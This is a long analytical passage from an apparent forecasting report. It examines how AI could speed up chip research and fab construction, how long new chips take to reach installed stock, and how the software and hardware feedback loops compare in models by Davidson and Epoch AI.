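Davidson and Epoch AI use the same law of motion for chips as for software, with FLOP per dollar in place of software efficiency. Davidson fitted it to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar, a 32-fold gain. For software, he found 1.25 doublings. According to *GATE*, his hardware data cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that trains most AI, from 2006 to 2022, and give a range of 4.3 to 7.1 doublings.

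Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives a similar number. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of that paper, puts the fall in research productivity on chips at 6.8% a year. At that rate, the required number of researchers grows 18-fold in about 42 years. Transistor counts doubled 21 times in 42 years, while the number of researchers doubled 4.2 times, so each doubling of researchers went with 5 doublings of density. In the law of motion, this means a beta of about 0.2 if there is no parallelisation penalty, so each doubling of density makes the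 same researchers 13% less productive.

Epoch AI starts from Davidson's fit but gets much lower returns. It sets beta to 0.4/5.2, or about 0.077, and cuts lambda from 0.4 to 0.14 because it assumes 1% more research spending adds only about 0.35% more research labour. Dividing 0.14 by 0.077 gives 1.8 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of spending. But Davidson's figure of 5 is already a return to spending, so the cut may make the same adjustment twice.

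Under Epoch AI's settings, spending ten times as much on hardware research makes FLOP per dollar grow only 1.4 times as fast. With the lambda of two-thirds from Davidson's full report, FLOP per dollar would initially grow 4.6 times as fast. Epoch AI assumes that FLOP per dollar is now growing 27.5% a year. Sustaining that rate requires research spending to grow 15% a year if the return is 1.8, but only about 5% if the return is 5.2.

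### Why extra spending takes years to matter

Davidson's rule depends on all research spending to date, and one year's budget is a small part of that total. If spending has grown 5% a year for a long time, the total equals 20 years of spending at the current rate, so another year adds only a twentieth to it.

Davidson expects annual spending to grow about 17% a year once investors recognise what AI is worth. If cumulative spending grew at that rate, FLOP per dollar would grow 85% a year, doubling about every ten months. But Davidson calculates that the growth rate of cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%. The table shows the path if the growth of annual spending jumps from 5% to 17% and the return is 5.

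| Years after the jump | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 8% | 42% |
| 8 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 | 12% | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 79% |

Davidson thinks this may be too slow. Annual spending could more than double in one step, and a doubling would immediately raise the growth of the cumulative total from 5% to 10%. He isn't sure the chip industry could use that much extra money well, because the supply of trained chip engineers is limited.

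AI may be able to provide such a step increase in research input, because a company can copy an AI engineer. Suppose AI doubles the research input of the whole chip industry in one year, and input then goes back to growing 5% a year. With a return of 5 and no parallelisation penalty, annual growth in FLOP per dollar jumps from 25% to 50%. It then falls to about 41% after five years and 36% after ten, because cumulative research input is growing faster than annual input.

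In Davidson's simulations, the automated share of tasks keeps rising, so progress speeds up. Ten years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time of FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years. It falls to 2.7 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left and 0.3 years in the last year. If each doubling of cumulative research doubles FLOP per dollar five times, a doubling time of 0.3 years requires the industry to do as much research in 18 months as in its entire previous history. New designs would then arrive faster than factories could put them into production.

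### Does a return of 5 hold for AI chips?

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but companies that buy AI chips care about FLOP per dollar. More transistors don't help the buyer if each one costs more. Designers can also get more FLOP from the same transistors by arranging them for the arithmetic that AI uses.

Transistor density has grown more slowly in recent AI chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper, compares Nvidia's H100 with its predecessor, the A100. Over about three years, density rose only 50% and the price per transistor went up. At that pace, density doubles about every five years, and a chip executive quoted in the paper gives the same rate for Moore's law today. If research input still grew 6.8% a year, the return to research would be about 2 instead of 5.

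The price-performance of AI chips has grown faster than that. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding by Hobbhahn and colleagues that it doubled about every two years in GPUs used for machine learning, partly because of specialised design. The H100 does about 3.2 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the A100. Higher transistor density accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the rest comes from better design, a faster clock and a much larger power supply. If the H100's price rose at least in proportion to its transistor count, FLOP per dollar rose at most 2.1-fold in three years. It therefore doubled every 2.8 years at the fastest, close to the three years in Davidson's forecast.

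Because the return is one growth rate divided by another, and research input grows slowly, small errors in the input make a large difference:

| Growth of FLOP per dollar | Research input grows 5% a year | 6.8% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (density, A100 to H100) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 23% (doubling every three years) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 35% (doubling every two years) | 7.0 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

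Some past gains were also one-offs. AI training tolerates imprecise numbers, so designers have built chips that work with 16 or 8 bits per number instead of 32. They can't continue this for long, because a number needs at least one bit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* estimates that such specialisation gave a gain of up to tenfold, on top of the two-year doubling. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, while the two-year trend gives 8 doublings over 16 years. A forecaster who counts a tenfold gain as ordinary progress over that period therefore gets a return about 40% higher than one who leaves it out.

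The Moore's law data also don't separate people from equipment. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money spent on test equipment and simulation computers counts as extra researchers. The estimated return therefore applies to people and equipment together, as it does in the software estimates. AI that replaces only the people supplies only part of the research input.

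Growing sales may also explain part of the fall in prices. A company that sells ten times as many chips spreads its design costs across ten times as many units, a saving that extra research labour doesn't produce. Prices also depend on how much of an improvement sellers pass on to buyers. The gap between the two H100 prices that Epoch AI uses, $30,000 and $40,000, is equivalent to about a year of progress at 27.5%.

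A return of 2 is therefore about as defensible for future AI chips as a return of 5. Suppose AI doubles hardware research for ten years, on top of 5% annual growth. With a return of 5, a dollar would buy 5.3 times as much computation after those ten years as it would have without AI, but with a return of 2 it would buy only 1.9 times as much.

### What AI does at each stage

Making a new chip involves five kinds of work. Architects decide how many computing units and how much memory the chip will have. Logic designers describe its behaviour in a hardware language such as Verilog, which looks like computer code. Verification engineers check that the description is correct, because an error in a finished chip takes months to fix. Layout engineers arrange the components and wires on the silicon. Process engineers develop the manufacturing steps that make smaller or better transistors.

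*GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that papers on AI for chip design increased 60-fold from 2017 to 2025, compared with 21-fold for papers on AI for software. It concludes that AI now generates designs quickly but that checking them remains slow and expensive. If simulation takes 60% of an engineering team's time on a design, instant generation makes the team at most 1.7 times as fast.

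Chip architects usually compare designs by simulating them clock cycle by clock cycle, and even one simulation can take a lot of computation. AI can learn from earlier simulations to predict a new design's performance with much less computation, so architects can reject most options without fully simulating them. The predictions may fail for designs or programs unlike those in the training data, which is a serious weakness when the aim is a new kind of chip.

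**Logic design.** Language models can write Verilog, but how well they do depends heavily on the test. In 2024, Nvidia reported that a system of AI agents solved 94% of the problems in a benchmark of short, self-contained circuits. In 2025, it published a harder benchmark of 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers, and no model solved more than 34% of the code-generation problems on the first attempt. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so 34% is a poor guide to late 2026. Still, the gap between the benchmarks suggests that success on short exercises doesn't mean AI can do the whole job. Much of what a designer needs to know, such as a company's unwritten rules for reusing old designs, never appears in a benchmark.

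Companies have also used AI to improve individual circuits. In 2022, Nvidia reported that AI had designed an adder 25% smaller than the best design software's version and just as fast, and that the H100 contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that Google's AI chips use for matrix multiplication. Google removed them from the design of a future chip after its engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Google said that its ordinary design software also found this saving at a later stage, so the chip gained little, but the example shows that AI can edit real hardware code.

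Tschand and colleagues find that AI is most reliable in verifying chip designs when engineers don't rely on its output alone. For example, a model can translate a written specification into logical statements, and a conventional program can then prove whether the design satisfies them. Engineers can trust the proof without trusting the model, but they still have to check that the statements match the specification's meaning. By common industry estimates, verification takes about half of the effort in a chip project, so AI's progress in verification matters more for the share of the work that is automated than its progress in layout, which has received more attention.

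**Layout.** The best-known case is Google's AlphaChip, which learns by trial and error where to put a chip's large blocks. In 2021, Google's researchers reported in *Nature* that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Google later said it had used the system in three generations of its AI chips. Over those generations, the number of blocks it placed rose from 10 to 25, and the average reduction in wire length compared with human layouts rose from 3.2% to 6.2%.

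Other researchers disputed the result. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the step in which the system learns from earlier chips, used much less computation and stopped training too early. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Neither side's tests settle the dispute, because the San Diego group did not run the method as Google does, and outsiders can't examine the chips on which Google reports its success.

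The dispute matters less for a forecast than it may seem to. Conventional software already did much of chip layout before AlphaChip, so a better program partly replaces an older one and adds little to the automated share of the work. The quality gains are also small compared with the trend in computation per dollar. Wires that are 6% shorter save some power and time, but doubling FLOP per dollar requires a 100% improvement.

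**Process technology.** AI can suggest which materials or machine settings to try and look for patterns in the measurements, but engineers still have to run the experiments. A test wafer goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, which take two to three months for an advanced chip. Suppose engineers need ten weeks to make a test wafer and three weeks to analyse it and plan the next one. If AI did the analysis and planning instantly, the cycle would shorten from 13 weeks to 10, a speed-up of 1.3 times.

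### How much of hardware research this covers

Nobody publishes the cost of each stage for the whole industry, but company budgets give a rough split between design and process technology. *GATE* lists the 2022 research spending of five large companies.

| Company | Research spending, 2022 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $17.5 billion | Chip design and process technology |
| TSMC | $5.5 billion | Process technology |
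| Nvidia | $5.3 billion | Chip design |
| AMD | $5.0 billion | Chip design |
| ASML | $3.4 billion | Machines that print circuits on chips |

Nvidia and AMD account for 28% of the five companies' research spending. If all of Intel's research spending went to chip design, design's share of the total would be 76%, and if half of it did, 52%. The estimate is crude because Nvidia and AMD also spend research money on software and the five companies are only part of the industry. Nvidia has greatly increased its research budget since 2022, which raises the design share.

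If design makes up 52% of hardware research, AI that did 40% of all design work and no process work would automate 21% of hardware research, and the minimum gain would be 1.26. If AI did all design work, the minimum gain would be 2.1, ranging from 1.4 to 4.2 for design shares of 28% to 76%.

These minimum gains depend on design engineers moving to process technology, but a Verilog specialist can't easily become an expert in etching silicon. If nobody moves, unlimited AI design work would multiply total research input by 4.3 at a rho of −0.5 and by 1.4 at a rho of −2. The larger figure applies only if better design can largely make up for slow progress in transistors. Design has been the largest source of improvement over the A100, but it has relied on gains that run out, such as those from shorter number formats.

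### Research equipment as a limit

In Davidson's model, machines and equipment do a fixed share of hardware research, which limits how fast it can go, as it does in the wider economy. His wild guess is that hardware research would go about 100 times as fast if unlimited AI did all the cognitive work with no extra equipment.

Under the CES formula, the maximum speed-up with unlimited AI and fixed equipment is the equipment's weight in research raised to the power 1/rho. If rho is −0.5, the guessed limit of 100 implies that equipment has a weight of only 10%. The table shows the limit for other values.

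| Weight of equipment | Limit at rho = −0.5 | Limit at rho = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 3.2 times |
| 30% | 11 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 1.4 times |

A weight of 10% seems low for process technology, where nearly every idea has to be tested in a factory. It is more plausible for chip design, where most tests are simulations, though these also need computers. A single limit for all hardware research therefore probably overstates how far AI can speed up work on process technology.

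The equipment limit has less effect before full automation. With an equipment weight of 10% and a rho of −0.5, AI that does half of the cognitive work multiplies research input by 1.8 to 5.7, compared with 2 to 8 without the limit. A forecaster who lowered the guess for the limit from 100 to 11 would get a range of 1.6 to 3.3.

Another limit is worldwide spending on hardware research, which Davidson caps at 1% of global output. That is about $1 trillion a year today, ten times the $100 billion that Epoch AI estimates the industry now spends.

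### Physical limits on chip efficiency

Hardware, like software, can improve only so far. *GATE* estimates the limit at 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, which is 5 orders of magnitude above the H100, with a range of 3 to 7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI based this estimate on a method proposed by Davidson, which starts from the energy a computation needs.

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which turns some energy into heat with every operation. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that CMOS chips could reach about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, give or take a factor of five. Epoch AI assumes that electricity falls from $0.10 to $0.01 per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. At that price, a dollar of electricity would power about 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP per year over a chip's assumed ten-year life.

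The comparison with today's chips uses the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers but a ceiling for 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. With 16-bit numbers in both places, the ceiling is about 10^22, 4 factors of ten above the H100.

The method also counts only the cost of electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour it uses roughly $6,000 of electricity in ten years, much less than its purchase price. For FLOP per dollar to come near the ceiling, the chip would have to become almost free. If chips kept today's price per watt, FLOP per dollar could rise only through better energy efficiency. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, and the 16-bit limit is about 220 times higher. That leaves room for 2.3 orders of magnitude of improvement, less than the bottom of the range in *GATE*. Prices per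 watt could fall, especially if competition reduced Nvidia's profits, so 2.3 is a cautious figure. Epoch AI accepts that other bottlenecks may limit progress before the energy limit is reached.

At 27.5% growth a year, FLOP per dollar increases tenfold in a little over eight years. At that rate, it would take 42 years to reach a ceiling 5 factors of ten away, 33 years to reach one 4 away, and 19 years to reach one 2.3 away. In *GATE*, growth slows gradually as hardware approaches the ceiling, as it does for software. After the first factor of ten, hardware progress would run at 80% of its unrestricted speed with the highest of these ceilings and at 57% with the lowest. The choice of ceiling would make little difference within a decade in a forecast where people do most of the research, but if AI speeds up chip research several times over, hardware could reach the lowest ceiling before full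 automation.

Epoch AI estimates a separate limit on the world's total computation, based on the heat that chips release. If computing used 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates each year, CMOS chips could do about 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. Epoch AI cites estimates of 10^29 to 3 × 10^29 for the current total, which is about a billion times lower. Its most pessimistic version assumes that computing never uses more energy than the world consumes today and that chips are much less efficient than the central estimate, and it still leaves room for more than a 100,000-fold increase. Both the heat limit and the price ceiling assume CMOS, so a different way of computing that wasted less energy could raise them.

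## From a new chip design to installed chips

A better chip design does not noticeably increase effective compute until factories have made the chips and companies have installed a significant number relative to those already running. How long this takes depends mostly on whether the new chip needs a new factory.

### From tape-out to a running data centre

At tape-out, designers send a finished design to the chip factory, or fab. The fab makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to produce a few test wafers. For an advanced chip, that takes two to three months. If engineers then find a serious fault, the fab has to make new masks and another batch of wafers. Volume production starts after that, and those wafers also take two to three months.

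Nvidia announced its Blackwell chip in March 2024. In August it told investors that it had changed a mask to get more working chips from each wafer, and that production would ramp up in the quarter ending in January 2025. Volume sales therefore began seven to ten months after the announcement, and even longer after the first tape-out.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two on a shared base. Processors, memory and packaging are handled on separate production lines, so the line with the least capacity determines how many finished chips a company can ship.

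Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff (2023) built an open-source model of the time from tape-out through packaging. They score a design by how much its time to market changes when the fab's production capacity changes. A design that reaches customers quickly when fabs have spare capacity may take much longer when they are full.

Installation can be quick. In 2024, xAI said it had built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days. It used an existing factory building and ran gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Getting new power from the grid can take far longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants completed in the United States in 2023 typically started operating nearly five years after applying for a grid connection.

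If the fab, memory, packaging and power are all available, about a year from tape-out to volume shipments is a reasonable guess.

### Building a new fab

A new generation of transistors may need a new fab, and any large increase in the number of chips needs one too. The two best-known sets of figures on construction times use different starting points.

| Period measured | Taiwan | United States |
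|---|---|---|
| Groundbreaking to production, average for 1990–2020 | 654 days (21 months) | 736 days (24 months) |
| Permits and design to first wafers, recent fabs | 19 months | 38 months |

The averages come from a study of 635 fabs by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. TrendForce, a market research firm, gives a world average of 682 days from the same data, with Japan fastest at 584 and Southeast Asia slowest at 781. The more recent figures come from Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

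The American figure is 14 months longer in the second row, partly because it includes permitting and design work before groundbreaking. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* attributes part of the slow pace in the United States to permitting rules with long assessment periods. According to Tom's Hardware, American builders also don't work around the clock.

The Taiwanese figure currently matters more for AI chips. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has over 90% of its capacity in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*.

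Individual projects often miss their dates. *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reported that TSMC would probably delay production at its first Arizona fab to 2025, and that its chairman was considering flying in engineers from Taiwan. Published dates for the second Arizona fab differ. *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), a list of fab projects, gives 2026, while Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, reports that TSMC moved the date up from 2028 to 2027.

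Intel has delayed its Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030, but the delay is a poor guide to how fast companies can build fabs. Intel slowed construction to protect its finances and, according to Fortune's *Intel was set to open a multibillion-dollar Ohio semiconductor plant in 2025* (2025), kept the option of speeding up again if customers wanted more chips.

A fab also doesn't reach full production as soon as its building is finished. The Chinese memory maker CXMT, for example, plans to install tools at its Shanghai expansion in the second half of 2026 and ramp up production in 2027. Adding most of a year for this to Exyte's 38 months gives about four years for a new fab in the United States. In Taiwan, the total is probably under three years.

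### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Once a new generation starts shipping, it has to build up a share of the installed stock. If the stock grows by a factor of G each year, every chip added is of the new generation and nobody retires old chips, then the new generation's share after t years is

share = 1 − G^(−t)

The share reaches half when the stock has doubled. This takes about 7 months at 3.3-fold growth a year, the recent pace that Cunningham and colleagues use for chips, and about 2.6 years at 1.3-fold growth. The stock would grow at roughly the slower rate if spending on chips doubled every three years, as Davidson expects, and chips didn't get any cheaper.

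The next table shows how much of the chip stock benefits from an improvement that researchers find today, if full automation is 3 or 10 years away. It adds a production delay of one year for a design that existing fabs can make, or four years for an improvement that needs a new American fab.

| Growth of stock per year | Production delay | Half the stock is new after | Share after 3 years | Share after 10 years |
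|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 1 year | 1.6 years | 91% | over 99% |
| 3.3 times | 4 years | 4.6 years | 0% | over 99% |
| 1.3 times | 1 year | 3.6 years | 41% | 91% |
| 1.3 times | 4 years | 6.6 years | 0% | 79% |

In the three-year forecast, an improvement that needs a new fab has no effect. A design for existing fabs reaches nearly the whole stock of installed chips if companies are buying chips very quickly, and less than half of it if they aren't. In the ten-year forecast, all of these improvements arrive in time to have an effect.

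However, the ten-year column overstates the effect of the hardware loop, because AI makes most of its contribution late. If AI starts doing a large share of chip research only three years before full automation, the three-year column applies to its discoveries, however long the whole forecast is. With a one-year delay, chip discoveries that AI makes in the final year cannot affect the date of full automation.

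These times assume that each new generation replaces the old one in the factory overnight and that no chips are retired. If the new generation's share of shipments instead rises steadily to 100% over a year, each half-way point comes about six months later. Retirement makes the half-way point come earlier. If 30% of old chips fail or go out of use each year and the stock still grows at the same rates, the half-way point comes 5.6 months after shipments start when the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, and 1.2 years after when it grows 1.3-fold a year.

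The largest training run can also switch to the new chips before they make up half of the world's stock. If the run uses 10% of the world's computation, as in Davidson's model, and the company running it gets a quarter of all new chips, the run can use only new chips once they make up 40% of the stock. That takes five months at the faster growth rate and almost two years at the slower one.

### Improvements that need no new fab

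A chip with a better arrangement of the same transistors can be made on an existing production line, so the only delays are tape-out, testing and production. The circuit improvements that AI already makes are of this kind.

AI could also help fabs get more working chips from their existing production lines. If a fab raises the share of working chips on each wafer from 60% to 80%, it gets a third more chips without new equipment or a new chip design. The effect on the total stock of chips is smaller, because the stock includes chips made in earlier years. After one year, the stock would be 8% larger than otherwise if it was growing 1.3-fold a year, and 23% larger if it was growing 3.3-fold.

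Other improvements require new machines in existing fabs. According to Manufacturing Dive, chip makers have taken some fabs offline to install a new generation of the machines that print circuits on wafers. A refit avoids most of the construction time, but the fab makes fewer chips, or none, during the work, which is expensive when demand is high.

Making smaller transistors in large numbers usually requires new fabs. A sudden push to build fabs could take even longer than their construction times suggest, because the companies that make fab equipment might first have to build factories of their own.

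### How the models represent the wait

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has a delay between hardware research and the production of leading-edge chips. The default is one year, an average over improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't. The cautious setting is 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a fab, and the aggressive setting is zero.

The model also tracks the stock of AI chips separately from each year's production, so a better design raises total computation only as new chips accumulate. How fast they accumulate depends on the doubling time for chip spending, which Davidson set at three years based on the recent growth of chip sales, the time it takes to build a fab, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

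A single average delay leaves out the most important difference in a short forecast, between chip designs for existing production lines and new kinds of transistor. A one-year delay is roughly right for the designs. But it implies that a new kind of transistor discovered three years before full automation would reach many chips in time, when it would really reach almost none. The model also has no separate limits for memory, packaging or power, and its delay stays the same however many companies are competing for the same factories.

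*GATE* takes the opposite approach and has no waiting time at all. Money spent on chips turns into computation immediately, but the price rises steeply with the speed of the expansion. Epoch AI explains this as the extra cost of producing many chips in a short time. If V is what the whole existing stock would cost at the normal chip price, and x is the computation added per year as a fraction of that stock, the total bill is

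cost = V/(χ × a) × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1]

By default, the exponent χ is 4 and the timescale a is 2 years, which Epoch AI based on the time needed to build a fab. The table shows how much more than the normal price the buyer pays.

| Computation added per year, as a share of the stock | Cost relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 150% | 21 times |

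*GATE* assumes that 30% of the stock wears out each year, so even replacing the lost chips costs 2.3 times the normal price. Replacing them and also growing the stock 3.3-fold a year means adding computation at a rate of about 150% of the existing stock a year, at 21 times the normal price. AI companies have recently expanded about that fast while paying far less than 21 times as much per chip. *GATE*'s default therefore probably makes fast growth too expensive, at least while AI chips can still take factory capacity from phones and other products.

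The formula also penalises better chips, because its adjustment cost depends on how much computation the world adds, whereas the burden on factories depends on how many chips they make. Suppose the stock is 100 units, loses 30 a year and gains 60, so that it ends the year at 130. If software efficiency doubles, effective compute ends the year at 260, because every chip benefits. If FLOP per dollar doubles instead and the factories make the same number of chips, the new chips provide 120 units and the stock ends at 190. With the adjustment cost and an unchanged budget, they provide only about 80, and the stock ends at 150. The formula therefore makes the hardware loop look weaker than it should for designs that can be made on existing production lines.

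*GATE* leaves out construction delays, which makes the hardware loop look stronger for improvements that need new fabs. If its planner suddenly wants far more chips, it can get them this year by paying enough, whereas no amount of money can get a real fab built in a month. Adding a delay to the standard version would change little after the first few years, because its planner foresees the future perfectly and would order fabs earlier. Real companies have to guess, and if they recognise the value of AI late, they have to wait years for new fabs.

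### Shortages in 2026

Memory is the clearest shortage this year. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung control production of high-bandwidth memory and have already allocated all of their 2026 capacity, Manufacturing Dive reports. Suppliers earn gross margins of 60–70% on it, so they charge 2.5 to 3.3 times what it costs them to make. *GATE* captures this kind of price increase, but not the fact that a customer without an allocation can't get the memory this year at any ordinary price.

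*Fab Tracker April 2026* also lists advanced packaging as limited by capacity. Leading-edge production is full as well. In a press article reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, an analyst explained that Intel can't ship more processors because it depends on parts from TSMC, whose most advanced lines Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and others have fully booked. AI that improved the yield of TSMC's lines would relieve this shortage, but the output of AI chips wouldn't rise much until there was enough memory to go with them.

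Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computation in the coming years. A shortage of power, unlike a shortage of memory, would give companies a reason to retire old chips early, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can double its computation by replacing its chips with ones that use half as much energy per operation. New designs would then spread through the stock of installed chips faster than the stock's growth rate suggests.

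### Could AI shorten the wait?

Davidson expects AI to raise the output of existing fabs and speed up the construction of new ones, years before it can do all cognitive work. He also expects chip makers to adopt AI quickly, because their factories don't deal with the public and so face fewer rules and less distrust. But he accepts that adoption may be slow enough for full automation to come before AI has had much effect on hardware.

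In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the reviewer thinks *GATE* handles the path from AI revenue to new fabs better than earlier models did. He thinks one of the most important questions in the field is whether AI can change how fast fabs go up, but he couldn't tell how *GATE* deals with it. He also raises the possibility that a vastly superhuman AI could bypass today's chip industry altogether, for example with nanotechnology. That would come after full automation, so it can't bring full automation forward.

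Before then, the savings have to come from ordinary construction. According to a report on SemiWiki, Exyte recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers build and test a digital model of the fab before construction begins, so that they find problems while they are still cheap to fix. AI could plausibly help with these models, with permit applications and with the detailed blueprints that Taiwan's experienced builders often don't need.

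The physical work is much harder to speed up. Semiconductor Digest reports that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work and can hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to pipes, cables and other services. AI that only does cognitive work can plan those connections but can't install them.

Comparing Taiwan with the United States gives a rough idea of what better organisation can achieve with existing technology. If American builders matched Taiwan's 19 months, the four-year delay would shrink to about 2.4 years. In the three-year forecast, an improvement that needed a new fab would then reach half of the stock at 3.3-fold growth and 14% at 1.3-fold growth, instead of none. Fabs that are already half built can't get that saving, so AI would have to be good at planning construction at the start of those three years.

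## Comparing the software and hardware loops before full automation

A chip design that AI improves may take years to reach data centres, whereas a better algorithm runs on chips that companies already own. Hardware research has larger returns, which make up for the delay. Forecasters therefore disagree about which loop does more to bring full automation forward, and some expect spending on chips to matter more than either kind of research.

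### One condition for every loop

In their 2026 paper on innovation networks, Davidson and colleagues put all of these loops into a single condition. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps speeding up, when

f_Y + r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + r_A × f_A/(1 − α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A), which raises productivity everywhere else. Each r is the return to research in the corresponding field. Capital's share of national income is α, so labour's is 1 − α.

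To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. AI labour is software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × money spent on running AI, and that money grows in line with output. The extra labour then feeds back in four ways:

- Software research input rises by f_S%, so software efficiency eventually rises by r_S × f_S%.
- Hardware research input rises by f_H%, so FLOP per dollar eventually rises by r_H × f_H%.
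- Output rises by f_Y%, once companies have used part of the gain to buy more machines and buildings.
- General research raises productivity by r_A × f_A%. Dividing by 1 − α adds the machines and buildings that the higher output pays for.

The sum is the percentage by which AI labour rises in response to an initial 1% increase, so each round of feedback is larger than the last if the sum is above 1. When AI does only software research, this condition reduces to f × r > 1, the threshold for the software loop alone.

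Davidson and colleagues took their returns from past research data. The weights are about 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research and 0.53 for general research. The 0.53 is already divided by 1 − α, so with a labour share of 60% it corresponds to an r_A of about 0.32.

| What AI automates | Weight | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | about 1 | about 100% |
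| Hardware research only | about 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research equally | about 6 | 17% |
| Every part of the economy equally | about 7.5 | 13% |

Hardware research supplies two-thirds of the total weight when AI automates everything equally. Production and general research, which feed back by raising output and therefore spending, supply a fifth. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a hardware research task about ten times the weight of a production task, but the weights in the underlying paper imply five times.

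Suppose AI does 40% of software research, 10% of hardware research, and 5% each of production and general research. The terms are 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.03, which add up to 0.98, just short of the threshold of 1. Automating one more percentage point of hardware research would raise the total to 1.03, whereas it would take almost two and a half more points of software research to reach 1.

Growth also rises steeply as the sum approaches 1. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double long-run growth, and automating 13% makes it explosive. At 8%, each 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of about 0.6%, and at 13% the further increase is almost 1%.

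Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of full automation and found that automating all production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. This fits the weights in the condition, where full automation of production contributes 1 and full automation of general research contributes only 0.53.

### How fast the simulated explosions happen

Davidson and colleagues note that if the sum is only slightly above the threshold of 1, growth may take many decades to become explosive. They simulated how long it takes to reach a singularity, the moment when output in the model becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something outside the model must limit growth by that date.

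| Share that AI automates | Sum in the condition | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% of everything | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 |

The case in the last row gets there first even though its sum is lower than that of the row above, probably because software efficiency already triples every year, while FLOP per dollar grows by about a quarter. If AI doubles the research input in both fields, the annual gain in software efficiency is therefore far larger at first.

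These dates are too early for a forecast because the simulations hold the automated shares constant from the first day, give a new chip design its full effect with no wait for a fab, and have the economy invest a very high share of its output. The wait for fabs matters more in the six-year case than it looks. The sum in that case is 1.33, and 0.25 of it comes from automating 5% of hardware research. Without that contribution, the sum would be 1.08, and the explosion would be much slower.

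The six-year result also depends on software returns. If r_S is 0.83, the value for a 2.5-fold yearly gain in training efficiency, the sum is 1.16. If r_S is 0.37, the value for algorithms tested only at small scale, the sum falls to 0.70 and growth never becomes explosive.

### The case that software comes first

One argument for the software loop is its speed. A company can test an algorithm in days or weeks, then use the better AI in its own research without having to persuade a customer or supplier. AI also currently does a larger share of software research than of chip research, because so much of software research is coding.

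The most detailed version of the argument concerns the end of the process. Davidson and Houlden consider a company whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies thinking 30 times as fast, and they hold the company's chips fixed. Based on surveys of AI researchers and a list of specific things such AI could do, they estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

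They give a 60% chance that the company would make more than three years of overall AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They attribute half of recent progress to compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress.

Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they assume that the company never pauses to check for safety or legal problems. Their result is about the period after full automation. It supports the software-first view of the earlier period only indirectly, because automating half of the research gives a much smaller speed-up. But it shows how much faster software can respond than hardware. A company with a fixed stock of chips could see most of the gain within a year, which is about the time a new chip design takes to go from tape-out to volume shipments.

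### The case that compute and spending matter most

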